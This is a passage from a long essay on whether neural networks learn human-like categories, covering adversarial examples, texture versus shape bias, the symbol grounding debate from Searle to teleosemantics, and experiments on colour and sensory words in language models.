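The calculation explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why a network would give weight to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns are good evidence. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With the label *y* written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so it tends to point towards the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker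 has made the worst change allowed to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training does not favour robust features, because only usefulness lowers the loss.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. When the researchers picked the false classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%. In a harder version, they gave all the photographs from one class the same false label, so a network that relied on the features people see would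 have learned the wrong answers. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned patterns that people don't notice but that also help to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they noted that another researcher, Nakkiran, had constructed some that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the invisible patterns are less useful than ordinary features, because otherwise a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Still, the experiment with false labels is hard to explain unless at least some of the patterns are predictive. A network that uses them has done what training required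 but has learned a different category from the human one.

### Whether the same changes affect people

Predictive patterns might also have some influence on human vision. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers had altered one to push networks' classifications towards one class, such as "cat", and the other to push them towards a second class, such as "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose which version looked more like a cat. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, they chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, slightly but reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make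 the alterations chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

People therefore seem somewhat sensitive to these patterns but give them far less weight. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons. Human visual experience is richer than any training set, and people use vision for many purposes besides naming things. Typical image classifiers also represent three-dimensional structure only implicitly, if at all, and lack the feedback connections found in the brain.

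Studies with more conspicuous adversarial images disagree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels machines give a wide range of these images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and to the limited choice of answers. When its researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

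Adversarial training can discourage a network from using fragile features by replacing the loss on each example with the worst loss an attacker could cause by a small change to it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also brings a network's categories closer to human ones. They took four adversarially trained classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them strongly disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier predicted an individual's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

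The classifiers' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because participants chose between two labels for each picture and one classifier of the pair favoured each label. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. For a fairer comparison, the researchers tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training evidently doesn't produce human categories, though we can't tell from pictures designed to cause disagreement how often it would arise in ordinary use.

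### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what networks learn is that they recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

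The researchers then repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label but shape mostly did. When they trained the same architecture on these pictures, its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%.

A further test showed why the original network could do well on ImageNet without learning shape. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. ImageNet had therefore left the choice between texture and shape largely open, much as the toy pictures had for position and shape.

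Later work has questioned whether "texture" is the right description. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the foreign texture had an advantage because it filled the background of the hybrid pictures as well as the object. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have influenced them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first criticism. Removing the texture from the background alone raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Some of the rise from 22% to 81% may therefore be due to how the test works.

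Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, or took out the colour. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that 20 human participants and some of the networks kept. CLIP is a network that learned to match images with captions.

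| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Older-style networks depended most on local shape, the form of small parts such as an ear or a wheel. Training the same ResNet-50 design with a modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept after the finer shuffling, and CLIP came within a percentage point of people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions encourage more human-like representations. But DeiT, a network of CLIP's size that did not learn from captions, retained 73%, so captions may account for only a little of the improvement. Modern recipes also often train networks on pictures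 with pieces missing, which may prepare them for a test with shuffled pieces.

The same researchers trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. It relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates often differ mainly in texture. The network's design stayed the same while the features it relied on changed with the data, so the preference for texture or local shape can't be a fixed property of the network.

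Current systems still show parts of the older pattern. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture on a small set of hybrid pictures, and that adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that larger systems that answer questions about images performed well below human levels on both shapes and textures. The models did much better with the shapes of recognisable objects than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may have changed. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes four families of shortcut that such systems can take, including relying on the usual answer to a question and matching words without regard to how they relate. It provides a way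 to test for these shortcuts but doesn't establish how often today's models use them.

### What a body could add to the examples

Nothing in this mechanism mentions a body, but a body could still change which examples the learner gets.

Someone who can act can break up a misleading correlation. A farmer who leads a cow onto the beach finds out that it is still a cow. In the worked example, placing animals on backgrounds at random would reduce the background's weight from 2.94 to zero, which passive observation of ordinary pastures would never do. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes work reporting a related difficulty in text-only language models. When asked what would happen if somebody changed something, they tend to rely on what usually occurs together. But the learner doesn't have to intervene itself. Researchers intervened on texture by using software to make the repainted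 version of ImageNet.

Movement also provides varied views. Yuille and Liu describe a network that had learned to detect sofas from ImageNet. When researchers showed it a computer-generated sofa from different angles, its average precision ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect. A toddler walking round a sofa would see most of these views within a minute. Developers could generate them with the same graphics software if they thought to vary the angle. Deep Learning with Python uses "known unknowns" for variations that developers anticipated and put into the training data. The toddler has an advantage because moving about also produces variations that nobody planned.

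The average loss counts every example equally, however serious the consequences of an error, so mistaking a cyclist for a shadow can add no more to the loss than mistaking a spaniel for a setter. People remember painful mistakes, such as burning a hand, far better than others. Engineers can imitate this by giving some errors a larger loss, but they have to know which errors are serious and have examples of them. Yuille and Liu point out that data for self-driving cars almost never include a baby sitting in the road. Human drivers know to brake in that situation, even though few have encountered it.

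The baby in the road illustrates a limit on both kinds of learner. Ten backgrounds, ten viewpoints, ten kinds of lighting and ten things that might stand in front make 10,000 combinations for a single object. Yuille and Liu argue that there may never be a dataset big enough to cover such combinations, except in medical imaging, where the surroundings vary little. No person experiences all the combinations either, so if people handle new ones better than networks do, the way they learn from experience must matter too. Yuille and Liu propose models that represent objects as combinations of parts and capture how the three-dimensional world produces images. A body might help a system learn such models, but Yuille and Liu don't claim that it needs one.

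Having a body doesn't prevent shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote they heard from another researcher about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

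## Whether a representation can refer to the world without a body

A network that identifies cows by the grass behind them is mistaken about cows only if something inside it stands for cows. If nothing does, it has just produced a number that people read as "cow". Philosophers argued about this problem long before modern deep learning. Most of their examples involve language, because a system can write fluently about cows without receiving a picture of one.

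### A room and a dictionary

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a detailed manual in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the shapes in the manual, and he passes back the characters it lists. His answers would convince any Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of them. In Searle's view, a computer is in the same position. It has syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shapes, but no semantics, the connection between symbols and what they are about.

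The weakest step in Searle's argument is the inference that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside doesn't. Searle is only one part of the system, and a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle replied that he could memorise the manual and still understand nothing, but this assumes that any understanding in the system would have to be his. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, instead disputes the gap between syntax and semantics. To follow a rule about a symbol, a machine must at least identify the symbol, and he counts this as minimal semantic content. But someone can recognise the character for "cow" every time without knowing that it means cow. Havlík also treats the success of neural networks as evidence against Searle. It does count against Searle's belief that abilities such as recognising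 faces depend on the biology of the brain, but it doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, which already assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle never explained what he meant by understanding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols in a machine could have intrinsic meaning, meaning that doesn't depend on somebody interpreting them. Suppose a being that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. It looks up the character for "cow" and finds more characters, whose entries contain only more characters. After years of study it may know exactly which strings follow which, but it has no way to connect any of them to actual cows.

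Harnad's solution was to ground symbols in learned sensory categories. The system would store iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto its sensors, and learn categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The symbol "horse" would be connected to the learned category of horses, and "stripes" to the learned category of stripes. The system could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having encountered one. On this account, only a fairly small stock of words must be grounded directly in the senses, and the rest can be defined using those words. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at learning the categories, so the cat-and-dog classifier is roughly the kind of component he had in mind, and a text-only language model lacks one.

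### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other typed messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

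Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could keep up small talk, and that it might get away with calling A's new invention, a coconut catapult, a great idea, since B used to write such things. But when A reports a bear attack and asks how to fight the bear off with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. It has only ever received the form of messages, the marks themselves. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that nobody can learn this relation from form alone.

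The story claims that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a group of objects in front of it, and that it couldn't give sensible help in a situation unlike those in the messages. The second claim has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models, since current chatbots readily give advice about bears. This doesn't quite refute the claim, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while the models have been trained on many texts about bears, and most have also been trained on human feedback and images. Still, anyone who wants to keep the argument now has to base it on the first claim.

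That claim is about recognition, and people can refer to things they can't recognise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it in a community where other people could tell the difference. The octopus also learned "coconut" from people who could recognise coconuts, so its own failure to recognise one doesn't settle what its word refers to.

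Coelho Mollo and Millière also dispute the sharp line between form and meaning. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for things that belong together in the world tend to occur together in text. The form of language therefore carries information about the world. But carrying information is not enough for reference. Smoke in an empty forest carries information about fire, but nobody thinks it is about fire in the way the word "fire" is.

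### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière put *The Vector Grounding Problem* online in 2023 and published the final version in a journal in February 2026. They ask Harnad's question about vectors instead of symbols, and they distinguish five senses of grounding.

| Sense of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with the thing it stands for | A map of Paris with the city |
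| Sensorimotor | A word with stored perceptions and movements | "Football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of kicking |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | Language with a store of information | A medical program's questions with its database of infections |

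They single out the referential sense by elimination. Each of the other four connects representations to other representations, or assumes that some of them already have meaning. Linking a representation to a database entry about dogs, for instance, helps only if the entry already refers to dogs. This also rules out Harnad's own solution, since a stored image of a horse is another representation. They admit a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences those words allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their conclusion about language models but accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

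The elimination shows that sensorimotor grounding alone isn't enough for reference. The senses may still matter to reference, because a person's memory of what a horse looks like usually comes from actual horses, and this causal link might be what makes the memory refer to them.

### Causes and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive account on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by what it is for. They derive two conditions from these theories.

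The first condition is causal. The state inside the system must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire. Neurons in the visual cortex that fire when an edge is in view meet this condition, but so does almost every effect of anything, which makes the condition far too weak on its own. It also doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke from a stage machine, for example, is not a mistaken claim about fire.

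The second condition makes error possible. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because past hearts survived and spread through pumping. Likewise, the function of edge-detecting neurons is to signal edges, because evolution kept them for doing so. To misrepresent is to fail at this function, as these neurons do when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge. A state therefore refers to something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning preserved the state for doing so.

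Language models can easily meet the first condition, though only indirectly. People saw, handled and argued about things, then wrote about them, and that text shaped the models' weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people know about enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, but people can still refer to it because a chain of testimony connects them to those who have. In a 2026 post about the paper, they concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on such chains. A person who learns about uranium from a book has experienced metal, heat and illness directly.

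The second condition is much harder to meet. If training has selected a language model's internal states only for predicting text, they seem to have no function that concerns uranium.

### Selection by human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière find the missing function mainly in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Suppose they judge only by factual accuracy and prefer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon". Training then reduces a loss of this form:

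loss = −ln σ(β [ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − ln(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))])

Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. The model being trained gives them probabilities *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*), and *p*₀ denotes their probabilities before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the model makes *a* more likely and *b* less likely than they were before. Internal states that carry information about where the tower stands help lower the loss, so training strengthens them. On the teleosemantic account, this gives them the function of carrying that information, so a later false answer about the tower can count as a misrepresentation.

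The weak premise is that this selects for accuracy. The formula depends on the world only through the judges' choice of *a* over *b*. If most judges believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training strengthens whatever states lead the model to agree with them. Where the judges are right, the training history is compatible with the states having been selected either for tracking the facts or for tracking what judges believe. The cow detector had the same problem when shape and background agreed on nearly all its training pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate judges who reward only truth, and in a footnote they set aside as misguided the general worry about exactly which content a state has. But the dispute here is entirely about whether the states represent the facts or the judges' beliefs.

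Their argument is stronger where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers can also reward a model for writing code that passes tests, and whether it passes depends on what the code does when a computer runs it. Internal states that help with this have been selected for something outside the text, even if it is only the behaviour of other programs.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is a marginal procedure. Most of what makes language models impressive comes from predicting text, so it would be odd if a late adjustment determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate. Many simple organisms have internal states with meaning, and a complicated system could produce impressive text without having any such states.

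They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text could be enough by itself in some areas. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on written lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed an internal encoding of each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a piece in the encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that a network can recover structure that nobody wrote into its input. It is weaker evidence that the network's encoding refers to the world, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so the network could be tracking a property of the list. No text determines in this way whether the rope on somebody's island is strong enough for a catapult.

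### Images and bodies

If reference depends on selection, adding sensors to a model need not help it refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's success or failure never changes the language model's weights, so the model has the same training history, and on this account the same referential grounding, as before engineers connected it to the robot. This is a convincing argument that a body is not sufficient for reference. The claim that a body is unnecessary depends on the more doubtful argument about human feedback and text prediction.

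Their treatment of images is harder to defend. They doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, has referential grounding, because its training selected only for correct matches. But whether a photograph matches "a dog on a beach" depends on what was in front of the camera, and a state that tracks dogs would help with many such matches. If training to predict moves can select for states that track a board, it isn't clear why training to match captions could not select for states that track dogs. A defender could answer that CLIP might rely on shortcuts instead, but a language model might do the same.

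Coelho Mollo and Millière are more positive about robots whose training includes the results of their actions. The network RT-2 starts from a model trained on text and images, then learns movements that achieve goals. In their 2026 post, they add that recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from combinations of images, language, body position and movement. Some internal states survive this training because they help the robot achieve its goals, which gives them a function tied to physical objects. They therefore think a body can supply reference if its successes and failures shape the network.

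### Whether borrowed grounding counts

Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2024), written partly as a dialogue with ChatGPT. He admitted that its abilities had surprised him and that nobody fully understood how it achieved them, but he denied that it understood anything. He argued that words can get their grounding from other words only by depending on words that people have grounded directly through their senses. A language model draws on so much text shaped by human grounding that it can do very well without any of its own.

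In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue formally that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between collections of things. One route in their diagram runs from a person's question through texts to claims about the world. Another runs from the question through a prompt and a trained model to an output, which a person has to interpret before it becomes a claim. The diagram also has an arrow for experience, which connects people, but not the model, directly with the world. A person can use the sentence "Snow is white" to make a claim about snow, but in their view a model can only rearrange quoted material into new quoted material.

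The diagram makes the position clear but doesn't prove it. A longer chain connects the world to the model through the people who wrote the texts, and Floridi and colleagues accept that this might give a model derivative reference. The disagreement is then about whether derivative reference is enough. In their own example, someone who writes about Paris in an encyclopedia may be connected to the city by having visited it or by having read reliable documents. If reading is enough for that writer, they need to explain why it is never enough for a model.

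Harnad offers the best explanation available to those who think reference requires sensory grounding. A writer who has never seen Paris can understand the word through others they have grounded directly, such as "street" and "river". A text-only model has no directly grounded words, whereas a blind person who learns colour words does. It is coherent to require that some of a system's concepts have direct contact with the world before others can be grounded through them, but this premise needs its own defence.

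Floridi and colleagues appear to require more than direct contact with the world. They say that even a robot only processes digital representations of sensor data, which falls short of human experience. But the brain also receives light only as nerve signals from the eye, so the digital format can't be why the robot falls short. They also argue that people ground their words by taking responsibility for them, since anyone who asserts that snow is white can be asked to justify it. That seems right about assertion, but a map can represent Paris without being able to justify what it shows.

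Cojocariu makes the same complaint about the selection condition. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Developers select language models for producing adequate language, so whatever connection this selection has with the world comes from the human raters. This is a fair objection to the step from raters' preferences to facts, but it has less force against training in which a robot drops a cup, because whether the cup breaks doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

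### Thinkers without senses

Everything so far assumes that reference needs some causal connection with the world, however indirect. Chalmers allows that a being could think without any senses, and he calls such a being a pure thinker. The easiest kind to imagine spends its life on mathematics and works out, for instance, that there is no largest prime number. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel had already described such a being, Zoe, to argue that thinking involves its own kind of conscious experience. Chalmers sympathises with that argument, but his pure thinkers would be possible even if it were wrong.

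A pure thinker's thoughts would get their content from the role each one plays in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had used a similar idea to defend language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), offering such roles as an alternative to reference. Chalmers makes the stronger claim that content of this kind can have full truth conditions, so a pure thinker can be right or wrong about how things are.

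Philosophers can object to this in several ways. Chalmers himself notes that strong externalists, who hold that content depends on a thinker's surroundings, may deny that pure thinkers think at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words, which suggests a milder objection. Inference may fix the meaning of "and", and perhaps of "prime", but not of "coconut". Floridi and colleagues raise a third objection, against Piantadosi and Hill, that would also apply here. They say human conceptual roles already depend on experience and social practice, so a copy of the roles alone would leave out the content that experience and practice provide.

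The words "left" and "right" show the limits of inference. From text, a being without senses could learn that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. These relations would all hold in a mirror image of the world, where "left" meant right, so the being could reason correctly about both words without being able to tell which side was which. A causal account handles this case better, because the model's word comes from people who used "left" for the left and so inherits that referent. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* combines the two ideas. It proposes that if models refer at all, it is because human reference has left traces in the relations between words, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

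Chalmers's argument therefore works best against a general rule that nothing can think without senses. If that rule is false, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that it doesn't think. But the argument doesn't show that a language model does think, or that it thinks about things in the world, such as coconuts.

### Reference without reliability or resemblance

A model might do everything it now does without referring to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a case in which a computer sets a new language model's weights at random and, by coincidence, they all match those of a fully trained chatbot. They call this the Swamp LLM, after an older thought experiment about a man whom lightning assembles in a swamp. It has no training history, so on their account its states have no functions and refer to nothing. Yet for every question, it would give the same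 answers with the same probabilities as the trained chatbot.

Reference still helps explain something in this example. The history of selection explains why the trained model gets so much right, while the Swamp LLM is merely lucky. But someone who knows that the two models have identical weights has no reason to prefer the trained model's advice. Cojocariu similarly argues that no test carried out in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If he is right, a lack of grounding is no reason to expect bad answers on such a test.

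Conversely, a system can refer to the world and still be unreliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that often invents facts can have states that refer to the world, as long as training selected those states for carrying information about it. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their 2026 post, asked how such a model differs from the simple controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine running steadily. Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that simple organisms can have states with meaning, and they say that such states require neither understanding nor consciousness. If a thermostat can represent the temperature, then reference is too common to show how far a system can be trusted.

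Floridi and colleagues do connect grounding with reliability, since they regard hallucination, the invention of unsupported claims, as intrinsic to models that lack it. Their definition doesn't establish the connection. For a person in situation *h*, they call the model's answer sound when

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

This definition counts a claim as a hallucination if a reader would take it from the model's answer but an ideally informed person could not draw it from reliable texts. That includes the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. It also includes a shop chatbot's correct explanation of how to write some Python code, because the shop's own documents don't cover programming. A false claim that the reliable texts happen to support would not count. The definition measures agreement with a chosen body of human writing, and a model's answers could agree with that writing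 more or less closely whether or not its representations refer to the world.

Reference also doesn't require a model to divide up the world as people do. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models may have partly or wholly alien content, because their training rewards things that never mattered to any animal. A state might pick out a real feature of the world that helps with prediction but has no word in any human language. The network that learned to recognise cats by patterns invisible to people may already be an example. Some of its states may well refer to something in photographs of cats, but that wouldn't make its category any closer to the human one.

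## What language models recover of sensory and bodily concepts

Researchers can measure how closely a model's categories match human ones. Words about the senses and the body are a good first test, because a model's lack of a body should matter most there. If a model trained only on text arranges words like "lemon", "velvet" and "kick" much as people do, then text carries more information about sensory experience than we would expect from the embodiment explanation.

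### How text carries sensory structure

Words for similar things tend to occur in similar contexts. People write "crimson" and "scarlet" about blood, lipstick and sunsets, and "navy" about suits and uniforms, so a model that learns to predict words benefits from giving "crimson" and "scarlet" similar vectors. Writers choose these words by how things look, so the arrangement of the vectors partly follows the arrangement of the colours, even if no text describes it. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) describes evidence that counts of which words occur together are also enough to recover some properties of geographical maps, presumably because people often mention neighbouring cities together.

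In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested how much of human colour perception text-only models recover. Their standard was CIELAB, a system that gives each colour a position on three axes: lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. They placed colour words in this system using data from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples. The position of "red", for example, was the average position of the samples people had called red.

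They tested three language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They put each colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the vector each model produced for the word. But BERT's vectors have 1,024 numbers and CIELAB's have three, so they couldn't compare the two sets of positions directly.

### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing distances instead of positions. Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of items in each system, then check whether the pairs that are close together in one system are also close together in the other.

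In this invented example, a person and a model each rate four words from 0 to 5 for taste, smell and hearing.

| | Person (taste, smell, hearing) | Model (taste, smell, hearing) |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 5, 3, 0 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Noodles | 5, 2, 0 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Rose | 0, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| Thunder | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 4 |

To find the distance between two words, we square the difference between their ratings on each scale, add the squares and take the square root. The person's ratings for pasta and rose differ by 5, 2 and 0, so the distance is √29, or about 5.39. The four words make six pairs, which we rank from closest to furthest apart.

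| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pasta and rose | 5.39 | 2 | 3.74 | 3 |
| Noodles and rose | 5.83 | 3 | 3.32 | 2 |
| Rose and thunder | 7.07 | 4 | 5.74 | 5 |
| Noodles and thunder | 7.35 | 5 | 5.83 | 6 |
| Pasta and thunder | 7.68 | 6 | 5.39 | 4 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of ranks. With *n* pairs and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, Spearman's rank correlation is

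ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 8 and *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77. A value of 1 would mean the same order, and a value near 0 would mean no relation. The model never gave a 5, so its distances are smaller than the person's, but this doesn't lower ρ because only the order counts.

Researchers calculate the score in different ways. Some measure the angle between two vectors instead of the straight-line distance, and Abdou and colleagues used a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which usually gives lower numbers for the same data. Scores from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

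For the 18 most common colour words, Abdou and colleagues compared the models' representations with the human arrangement of colours. They found correlations of up to 0.26 for BERT and 0.25 for ELECTRA when the words appeared in sentences. The correlations were no longer reliable when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions. By this measure, the models had learned a fairly small part of the human arrangement from text.

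Simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and plain counts of neighbouring words scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The scores for BERT and ELECTRA are also slightly inflated because they come from each model's best layer. Much of the colour structure in these models therefore seems to come from simple patterns in which words appear together.

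Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched human perception less well, while those that describe many different nouns matched it better. Plain statements like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. This suggests that models learn colour relations more from ordinary usage than from such statements, although 18 words are too few to be sure.

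### Naming colours from a few examples

A model could represent the relations among colour words correctly without linking any of the words to the colour it names. Similarly, every relation between "left" and "right" in the last section's example would also hold in a mirror image of the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model given a few examples of what such words refer to could map the rest correctly.

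One study tested GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion weights, on colour codes. These codes give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so (255, 0, 0) is red. The prompt paired some codes with their names, mainly basic colours and shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name a colour from another part of the range, such as navy blue, from its code. Its weights did not change during the test. GPT-3 was scored as correct if the right name was among its three most probable answers.

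Web pages are full of tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised them. To check this, the researchers rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which paired each name with the wrong code but preserved the distances between colours. In a second control, they assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed those distances. They ran the same tests with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", marking each position with a single 1 in a small grid of zeros.

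| GPT-3, words not in the prompt | True pairings | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it must have used the relations between the words rather than memorised tables. The much smaller GPT-2 models showed little sign of this on colours, where the largest scored 19% with the true pairings and 16% with random ones.

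*Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests that the 34% figure may be too low, because "wine" counted as wrong when the answer was "dark red". But the scoring could also be generous, since plain "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". *The Vector Grounding Problem* takes the result as a sign that the model's colour geometry may nearly match that of the colour codes. That reading seems too strong for a model that usually failed to find the name in three attempts. The results for directions are more impressive, but there are only a few directions to choose from.

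These experiments suggest that the mirror-image problem is less serious in practice, because text can supply most of the relations and a small amount of contact with the domain can settle their orientation. However, the experiments concern domains with a simple geometry, and there is no known three-number code for the feeling of kicking a ball.

### Ratings for the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of words with the human ratings in the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The models rated about 4,442 words for each of the six senses and five kinds of bodily action in the Lancaster norms. They also rated words on seven of the Glasgow scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing named is. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone,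 while GPT-4 and Gemini had also received images.

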